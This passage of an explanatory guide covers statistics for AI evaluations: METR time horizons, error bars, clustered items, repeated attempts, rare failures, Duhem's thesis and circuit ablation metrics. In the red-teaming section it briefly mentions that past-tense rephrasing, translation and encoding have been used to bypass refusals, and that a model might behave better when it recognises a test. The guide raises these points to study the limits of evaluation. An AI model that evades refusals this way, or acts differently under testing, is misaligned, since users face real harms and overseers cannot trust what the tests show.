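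The noise correction is the least certain entry. Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. In data this noisy, the longest recorded times are more likely to be too long than too short, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate this inflation, he added more noise, measured the rise in horizons and extrapolated back to zero noise. He could not rule out any correction to the horizons from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

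Nearly all the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raised the 80% horizons. The new estimates mostly stayed inside METR's published intervals, which allow for a different draw of tasks and often extend by a factor of 2 in each direction. To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. The logistic curve did best when all AI models shared the same slope, which suggests that METR's separate slopes were fitting noise and that part of the difference between models' 80% horizons came from that noise.

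### Does human time predict difficulty?

All of Barry's logistic fits keep METR's central assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They estimated how difficult each task was for AI with a one-parameter item response model, and let the increase in difficulty per doubling of human time vary to fit the results.

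Across the whole suite, the time a task takes a person predicts well how hard it is for an AI model. Between 2 and 30 minutes, though, a task that takes a person ten times as long is only slightly harder for a model. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. A model with a 15-minute horizon may perform much like one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of any length.

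The bent curve predicted held-out results better than the straight one. It made the largest difference for GPT-4-era models, moving some of their horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation could bend again among tasks longer than a day, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal this second bend.

They also found that repeated attempts are far from independent. If METR's curve gave the true chance of success for every pair of model and task, and attempts were independent, all the attempts would have the same result in about 60% of the pairs. They had the same result in 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that wrongly assuming independence doesn't necessarily make the fitted curve wrong, but there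 is less evidence than the number of runs suggests.

When they plotted their estimates of ability directly, without converting them into hours, and stretched the scale to fit, the points matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart seems to show relative ability on these tasks very well, but the label on its vertical axis is partly wrong.

Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found little correlation between the two on questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result for a broad range of paid work. Even for software, OpenAI found that the prices of freelance programming jobs in a benchmark, which should reflect the hours they take, did not correlate with success, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

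### Realism and the choice of humans

METR's harshest critics accept its calculations but dispute what the results measure. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because a program scores every task, no task involves other people or agents, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes are rarely punished. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

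METR concedes most of the first point and listed these differences itself. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Kwa adds that developers can train AI models on anything a program can score, so a benchmark of such tasks will tend to overstate performance elsewhere unless its tasks are more realistic than the developers' training exercises.

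There is now some evidence from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. Rough logistic curves through the midpoints of each pair of ranges give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, whereas Opus 4.6 already had a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks in February. The horizon is therefore much shorter in real work, as Witkin and Naam would expect, but it still grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. These estimates are imprecise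 because each curve has only two points, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

The disagreement about human times is partly about which humans to use. Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler (2026) included them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reasoning that someone who failed after 5 hours would have needed longer than that to succeed. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of Barry's corrections lower them.

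Holmes and Schmitt went to the other extreme and measured AI models against the five fastest people to solve each Project Euler problem. By that standard, the best models of April 2026 had 50% horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours, with a doubling time of about 75 days, shorter than any that METR reports for software. But the tasks also differ, so the choice of humans may not be the cause.

### What survives a change of model

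If every recorded human time is twice the true one, every time horizon doubles, but the horizons' doubling time stays the same. An error alters the trend only if it changes with task length, and even then the effect is modest. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in recorded length, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose the recorded times are accurate for the shortest tasks but gradually drift to twice the true times for the longest. The true range is then 12.3 doublings, so the measured doubling time is only about 8% too short.

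ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this reasoning. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Kwa mentions a related worry, raised by his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the long tasks have estimated times, so an error confined to those estimates would distort the recent part of the trend, where it appears to accelerate.

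The trend is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the larger suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimated horizons for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. All four figures describe rapid exponential growth, and Nguyen and Fithian, who changed the statistical model much more radically, do not dispute it. It is therefore safe to conclude that horizons on self-contained software tasks have been doubling every few months, but much less safe to conclude that progress sped up in 2025. An interval of 5 to 66 hours for a single model is too wide to support a claim that one leading model is 20% ahead of another.

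Uncertainty about the current time horizon has a fairly small effect on forecasts. Growing from 12 hours in February 2026 to one working month, or 167 hours, takes 3.8 doublings, which means mid-2027 at 131 days per doubling. If the true horizon in February was only 6 hours, the date slips by one doubling, or about four months. Keeping the 12-hour start but using METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days moves the date to early 2028. Changes in the doubling time itself matter even more. Kwa notes that in one prominent forecast, changing the assumed rate of acceleration shifts the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

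Such a forecast also assumes that a month-long task differs from an 8-hour task only in length. Kwa points out that most month-long projects involve other people, and that METR's suite had no task in which an agent works with a human over several exchanges. The definition of a time horizon also leaves unclear whether an AI model with a three-year horizon would do the whole project alone or get feedback from a manager during it.

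## Decide how many items and attempts to collect

More data usually narrows an interval as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6. The amount of narrowing depends on how much the system's successes vary between items, between attempts and between groups of similar items. Every error bar depends on an assumption about that variation, and if the assumption is false, a narrow bar can miss the true value about half the time.

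### The standard error and where it fails

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error measures how far such a score typically falls from the true value:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For 80 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 72% to 88%. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true accuracy. The share that actually contain it is the method's coverage.

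*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for language models, treating the questions as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions. The interval therefore describes what NIST calls generalized accuracy. The approach also requires independent questions, and enough of them for their average to follow a bell curve (the central limit theorem).

With few questions, the formula can give absurd results. A model that answers 20 of 20 correctly has p = 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean 20 questions had proved the model perfect. For 19 of 20, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

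They simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy, then counted how often the intervals contained it. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. They did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also contained the true accuracy less often than they should.

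Two alternatives did well. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

For 20 correct answers out of 20, z²/2n and the square-root term are both 0.096, so the interval runs from 1/1.192 = 84% to 1.192/1.192 = 100%, a much more believable result. The Bayesian alternative assumes that all accuracies are equally likely before the test, and this assumption is then updated with the answers. After s successes and f failures, the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, whose middle 95% runs from 84% to 99.9% for 20 out of 20. For 80 correct out of 100, the Wilson interval is 71% to 87%, which is close to the usual one.

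The simulation somewhat favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. With other distributions, the method's coverage was generally still no worse than the usual intervals'. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but decline to name a sharp cutoff.

The figure of 92.5% is also an average over all accuracies, and safety tests often measure unsafe rates near zero, where the formula is least reliable. If a chatbot's true unsafe rate is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 prompts will contain no unsafe answer and give an interval of zero width. The interval will then include the true rate in only about 63% of all such tests.

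### Items that share a source

Test developers often write several questions about one passage or produce many variants of one problem. A model that misinterprets the passage may get all of those questions wrong, so its scores on them are not independent. When Miller accounted for this on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error about tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, it grew by only 10%.

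Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of items per source, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between sources. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, meaning items from the same source are no more alike than items from different sources, and rises to m when ρ is 1, meaning all the items from a source give the same result. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information.

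If 100 mathematics problems are made from 10 templates with 10 variants each, and ρ is 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Doubling the number of variants to 20 per template raises the design effect to 15.1, so the 200 problems are still equivalent to only about 13. More variants can never raise this number above 10 / 0.74, or 13.5, so the evaluator needs new templates to exceed that limit.

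The value of 0.74 comes from Qiu, who tested the formula on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics problems into templates. He drew 100 problems at a time, 1,000 times for each design, and scored a small mathematics model on them:

| Source of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.65 | 99% |
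| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.24 | 51% |

The intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, so an evaluator could not have detected the problem from the usual calculation. The standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.5, more than the 2.8 (the square root of 7.7) that the formula predicts. The first design used a large share of all the available templates, which left less to chance and made its scores unusually stable. When Qiu accounted for this, the predicted factor was 3.49, and the factor measured on held-out questions was 3.52.

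Sharing a source matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software projects. Across 129 coding systems, the median ρ was 0.034. The standard deviation for 40 randomly chosen tasks was 7.1 points, and it rose to 9.0 when the tasks came from only two projects. Coverage fell from 95% to 83% when all 40 came from one project. The correction can also leave every conclusion unchanged, as it did when *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language-model judges, recalculated its intervals by source document.

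Multiplying the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on both benchmarks. But the evaluator needs to know ρ and can't estimate it from a test with few sources. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole sources from the test itself, coverage was 85% with 10 templates, 53% with two software projects and zero with one, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. So he estimated ρ from other data. For SWE-bench Verified, published results from as few as three earlier systems worked nearly as well as results from ten.

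The correction did not work for the any-of-16 rate, where coverage on the most concentrated design reached only 76%. The value of ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so a figure from one model may not suit another. A good fit also does not prove that items share a source. When Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500 by subject and difficulty and drew whole groups at random, ρ came to 0.40, although the groups were only categories. The scores varied because the mix of easy and hard problems changed from draw to draw. Holding that mix constant removed the need to widen the intervals.

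### More items or more attempts

Repeated attempts at one item resemble items from one source, and the same formula applies. Let m be the number of attempts per item and ρ the share of the variation that comes from differences in the model's chance of success on different items. Agents A and B from the discussion of any-of-k rates are the extreme cases. A solves every task with probability 0.2, so ρ is 0. B always solves one fifth of the tasks and never the rest, so ρ is 1. With a budget of 200 runs, the standard errors of their one-shot rates are:

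| Plan | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 attempt each | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 tasks, 10 attempts each | 2.8 points | 8.9 points |

An extra attempt is worth as much as a new item for A and nothing for B. Most models lie in between. Miller works through a case in which a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes ρ one third. With 200 items and one attempt at each, the standard error is 3.5 points. It falls to 2.5 with four attempts at each item, and to 1.8 with 800 items and one attempt at each. Even unlimited attempts at the original 200 items could not bring it below 2.0.

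If the claim is about a wider population of items, and new items cost the same as new attempts on existing items, then new items are therefore at least as good. Extra attempts make sense when the evaluator has run out of good items, wants an any-of-k or all-of-k rate, or cares only about the particular items in the test.

Attempts by the same system can vary a great deal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores among ten runs of the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, because the software and hardware that run a model also introduce small differences. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. The model then planned to search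 for a piece of code in one run and to check the source in the other, and it solved the task only in the second.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These numbers apply to benchmark accuracy on the same 500 tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that the spread between reruns does not include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

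Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of attempts needed. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, a model at temperature 0 always answers a question correctly if its chance of success was above one half, and always fails if that chance was below one half. This removes the variation between attempts but triples the variation between items, which extra attempts cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score.

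An evaluator who cares only about benchmark accuracy still needs some repeats to know how precise the score is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five runs always agree, one run per task gives the same score as all five, but the evaluator can't know they agree from one run. They propose running every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, then setting the width of the score's uncertainty interval by how often the two runs disagree. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, this gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations than choosing the same number of runs at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

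Collecting more items or attempts doesn't help much if most of the uncertainty comes from somewhere else. On the safety benchmark where judges accounted for most of the variance, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings of the judging prompt would cut the standard error by 49% at 9 times the cost. Five wordings and eight repeats of every judgment would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also points out that adding items never removes the error caused by disagreement between judges.

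### Compare two models on the same items

If two models answer different questions, one may simply get the easier set. Giving both the same questions removes this source of luck, provided that the evaluator analyzes the difference on each question and not only the two totals. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions, which most do.

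Wang shows how much pairing and averaging can matter on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that solve about half the problems, a lead must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if each model has one attempt per problem and the analysis ignores the pairing. Comparing the models problem by problem or averaging over many attempts lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing removes the noise from differences in difficulty that the models share, and averaging removes the luck of single attempts, so either method alone leaves a large source of noise.

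Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, once the two models' scores were paired by item, variation between attempts was usually larger than variation between items. Extra attempts are therefore especially useful for comparing two models on a fixed benchmark. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest lead an evaluator can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so safety tests may behave differently.

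Chatbot A gave 8 unsafe answers and chatbot B gave 12 to the same 100 prompts. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.3 points if the analysis ignores that the prompts were the same. If seven prompts produced unsafe answers from both chatbots, one from A alone and five from B alone, comparing the answers prompt by prompt shrinks the margin to 4.7 points. The evidence that A is safer is still weak. If the chatbots were equally safe, each of the six prompts on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split of five to one or more uneven would occur 22% of the time. Pairing the answers would not help if no prompt produced unsafe answers from both chatbots, as might happen if A's failures were all bad medical advice and B's were all insults.

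### Rare behavior

When a test finds no failures, evaluators can still estimate how high the true failure rate could be. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate still reasonably consistent with the result, which is 3.0% for 100 trials. A good approximation is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), medical researchers recommend such bounds for complications that have not yet occurred, since the absence of cases does not mean that the risk is zero.

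| To show that the rate is below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

One unsafe answer in 30,000 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6 in 10,000. These limits also assume that the trials are independent. If the 30,000 prompts come in families of 25 paraphrases with a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the limit for a run with no unsafe answers rises to roughly 3.4 in 10,000.

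The numbers in the table come from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to provoke harmful behavior. Kaur argues that a clean result can be strong evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. The paper's main example is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on all 520 requests is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it strongly favors that rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

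For harms this rare, a single harmful answer is more informative than a clean result. It proves that the model can produce such an answer, while a clean result leaves that possibility open. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 trials, Kaur calculates that below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result would not double the odds in favor of the safer hypothesis. Claims about such harms therefore have to rest on other kinds of evidence.

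Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer trials. A trial here is a whole campaign, even if an expert tries 100 prompts and adapts each to the last response. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Getting the same evidence on a fixed benchmark with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,400 prompts. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5. To measure the team's success rate against unsafe models, an evaluator needs a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur found that developers almost never report such a check.

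Published results often leave the unit of counting unclear. In its report on Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic stated that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. As Kaur points out, this supports an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts, but users receive single responses, and Anthropic did not report how many of the responses were bad. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 bad responses.

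Larger samples cannot correct for test prompts that differ from real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. A model could pass every test prompt and still fail often on kinds of request that the test leaves out. This comparison covers ordinary users, though, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

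A model may also have learned to refuse particular wordings without learning to avoid the harm. Attackers have bypassed such refusals by rephrasing requests in the past tense, translating them or encoding them. Testing thousands more prompts in the original style would not reveal this weakness, but testing new styles might. Finally, if a model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, 30,000 trials without harm show only how it behaves when it suspects a test. Kaur assumed the harm rates in these calculations because few developers have published real ones, but these three problems remain whatever the true rates are.

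### Set the numbers before the test

To plan a comparison, Miller gives a formula for the number of items:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting and v is the variance of the difference on a single item. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models requires 969 questions, ignoring variation between attempts. If we include that variation, with one attempt per question and the even spread of difficulty described earlier, the number rises to about 3,900.

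For chatbots A and B, the 100 prompts can serve as a pilot that supplies rough values for the formulas:

| Claim | Independent prompts needed |
|---|---|
| A's unsafe rate, to within 2 points | about 710 |
| B gives unsafe answers 4 points more often than A | about 290 if their failures overlap as in the example, 880 if the failures are unrelated |
| A gives dangerous answers less than once in 1,000 prompts | 2,995, with no failures |
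| A gives dangerous answers less than once in 10,000 prompts | 29,956, with no failures |

If the evaluator writes the prompts as variants of a few templates, each number has to be multiplied by the design effect. With 10 variants per template and a ρ of 0.3, the 290 prompts become about 1,070. The numbers are also based on the assumptions that the evaluator tests one comparison chosen in advance, rather than picking the most striking of several, and that every mark is correct. But when the behavior is rare, a judge's false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures.

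## Treat the metric as part of the hypothesis

With enough prompts, an evaluator can show that a chatbot's score has really changed, but may still not know why. Suppose the evaluator is testing the hypothesis that extra safety training makes a chatbot safer. This hypothesis predicts a score only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, which must hold for the prediction to follow but aren't being tested themselves. Many of them concern the metric, such as the assumption that the judge marks correctly. If the prediction fails, the reason may be a false assumption rather than ineffective training.

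### Duhem's argument

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out the logic of such a failed prediction:

If H and A are both true, then O happens. O does not happen. Therefore H and A are not both true.

H is the hypothesis, A is all the auxiliary assumptions together, and O is the predicted observation. If O does not occur, logic alone does not settle whether to give up H or some part of A. Newton's laws, for example, don't predict where a planet will be until astronomers add assumptions about which other bodies are pulling on it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Adams and Leverrier blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, Leverrier again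 proposed an unseen planet, but nobody could find it. Newton's theory was at fault this time, and Einstein's replacement explained the orbit in 1915.

Instruments bring in further assumptions. Duhem points out in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physiologist who takes a temperature relies on the physics of the thermometer. In another of his examples, the conclusion depends on the choice of metric. Physicists then thought of light as a vibration in a medium, and F. E. Neumann had proposed a direction for the vibration in polarized light. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of light beams should produce light and dark bands. No such bands appeared, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had assumed that brightness measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposal is consistent with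 this result if brightness measures average potential energy instead.

Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel.

The philosopher Larry Laudan replied to Duhem that the logically possible ways of saving a hypothesis are not all equally reasonable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. The entry treats this as an incomplete answer to W. V. O. Quine, who extended Duhem's argument to all knowledge, because Quine held that even the rules of reasonable belief are open to revision. Evaluators rarely need to revise those rules to explain a score. Grünbaum, in *The Duhemian Argument*, adds that logic doesn't guarantee that a suitable change to the auxiliary assumptions always exists. Mayo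 (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, observes that scientists often solve the problem by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately.

That last reply works especially well for AI evaluations because the evaluator is often more like the watchmaker than the doctor, and can test some parts separately. For example, the evaluator can test the judge on its own, using answers that people have labeled. Other assumptions are harder to isolate, such as the assumption that a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects it is being tested.

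### When chatbot B's score goes the wrong way

Suppose the developer gives B extra safety training and predicts that the judge will flag fewer of its answers. Before the training, the judge flagged 160 of A's answers to 2,000 prompts (8%) and 240 of B's (12%). When the evaluator runs both chatbots again after the training, A, which has not changed, again gets about 160 flags, but B gets 300 (15%). If B's rate of flagged answers had stayed the same, chance would produce a change that large less than 1% of the time.

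The training may have made B worse. However, the prediction of fewer flags also required the judge to err equally on both versions of B, and the prompts to resemble what users now ask. A's steady score makes a general change in the judge unlikely, but the judge could still have trouble with B's new style. Each explanation leads to an observation that the others do not:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
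|---|---|
| The training made B less safe. | People who don't know which version wrote an answer find more unsafe answers from the new B, on real prompts as well as the test prompts. |
| The judge wrongly flags more of the new B's answers, perhaps because B now names the danger when it refuses. | People find that many of the 300 flagged answers are harmless. |
| The prompts no longer resemble use. B improved on what people ask now and got worse on the old provocations. | On a fresh sample of real prompts, people find fewer unsafe answers from the new B than from the old one. |
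| The new B ran under different settings, for example without its standing instructions. | The rise disappears when both versions run under the same settings. |

The evaluator can also work out how wrong an auxiliary assumption would have to be to explain the result. Suppose the judge was right about the old B, and the training really cut the unsafe rate on these prompts from 12% to 9%. Then at most 180 of the new B's answers are unsafe, so at least 120 of the 300 flagged answers must be harmless. If people read all 300 and find only 10 harmless ones, the developer can no longer blame false alarms for the result.

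A successful prediction needs the same scrutiny. If B's flags had fallen to 180, the training might have worked, or B might have learned to give dangerous advice in polite language that the judge misses. The developer might also have trained B on the test prompts. Evaluators are probably less inclined to look for such faults when they get the result they hoped for.

### How an ablation test defines the task

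In one well-documented case, from research on the inner workings of language models, the choice of metric affected what researchers were claiming. Some of this research looks for circuits, which are small sets of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe carry out a particular task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means overwriting the outputs of those components while the model is running so that the outputs no longer carry information about the input. If the model still does the task, they call the circuit faithful.

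Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the most studied example, a circuit in the early language model GPT-2. Its task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is Mary. Before choosing a word, the model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and the measure of success is the gap between the scores for the two names:

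faithfulness = 100% × (Mary − John, with only the circuit intact) / (Mary − John, in the full model)

A score of 100% means the circuit prefers the right name exactly as strongly as the full model does. A score below 0% means it prefers the wrong name, and a score above 100% means it prefers the right name more strongly than the model whose behavior it should explain.

Anyone who runs such a test has to make six choices:

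1. The size of the parts. Researchers can divide the model into whole layers, into smaller units such as attention heads (which move information between words), or into single neurons.
2. The kind of part to ablate. Overwriting a component's output affects everything that reads it. Overwriting one connection affects only a single reader, and it is also possible to ablate a whole path from input to output.
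3. The replacement value. This can be zero, random noise, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt.
4. The positions. The ablation can cover every word of the sentence or only particular ones.
5. The direction. Researchers can damage a normal run, or start from a run on an altered prompt and restore the normal values.
6. The target. They can change the circuit itself or everything outside it.

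Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. They then varied some of these choices, along with details of the calculation, for the GPT-2 circuit, whose discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections, not whole components | Much higher |
| Replace outputs with those from another prompt, not with an average | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
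| Ablate at every word position | Lower |
| Compute the average output from more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some versions of the test gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. The version closest to the discoverers' description of the circuit ablates connections at particular positions, and its median score was well over 100%.

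The last row of the table shows that the score can depend heavily on whether the gaps are combined before or after they are turned into percentages, a choice few readers would notice. Say the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Adding up the gaps first gives 5/5, or 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A circuit can also match the model on average while behaving quite differently on many single prompts. The middle half of the scores spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's gap between the two names is close to zero.

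Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of test can change whether a part of a model seems necessary, rather than just adding noise to the score. They illustrate this with a tiny model that other researchers had built by compiling a known program, so its workings were already known. For each position in a text, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, so its signal is the same for every text of the same length. Replacing that signal with the one from another text of the same length changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros removes the position and makes the model fail, so the connection seems essential.

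An earlier study used the zero-replacement circuit as the correct answer to grade three programs that search for circuits. The programs swapped in signals from other texts, or approximated such swaps, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the programs to work with connections and graded all three against the circuit that swapping requires. All three scored perfectly. The earlier scores were poor partly because the study had graded the programs against a circuit defined by a different kind of replacement from the one they used.

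Miller and colleagues write that "The ablation partly determines the task." For GPT-2, replacing outputs with zeros tests for a circuit that must work out that a name comes next and then pick the right one. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the name. These are different hypotheses, and the same circuit could be right for one and wrong for the other. Sometimes the way a circuit is described limits the choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should test it by ablating connections.

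To make circuits easier to test, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI in which most connections have a weight of zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They used one ablation method throughout, freezing each deleted part at its average value over the training text, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple Python tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The model could still do the tasks with only the circuit intact, and it did much worse when the researchers removed only the circuit.

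Gao and colleagues also made a prediction that did not rely on ablation. One circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. If the model works this way, a longer list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than another faithfulness score because it can't result from the choice of replacement value. But the researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, which they chose for their apparent simplicity. They also say that models of this kind are very inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the leading ones.

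### Choose a metric after seeing the results

A researcher with several defensible metrics can also pick one after seeing what each of them shows. Suppose the safety training had no effect at all on B, and the evaluator tries ten independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one "significant" result is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If a change to a system has no real effect, testing it on 20 independent metrics at the 5% level gives a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. About half of these false alarms show a decline, but with ten metrics the chance of at least one false improvement is still 22%. Metrics computed from the same responses are usually correlated, which lowers these figures. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of metrics, so each of ten metrics has to reach the 0.5% level. This keeps the overall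 chance of a false alarm at 5% or less even if the metrics are correlated, but it makes real effects harder to detect.

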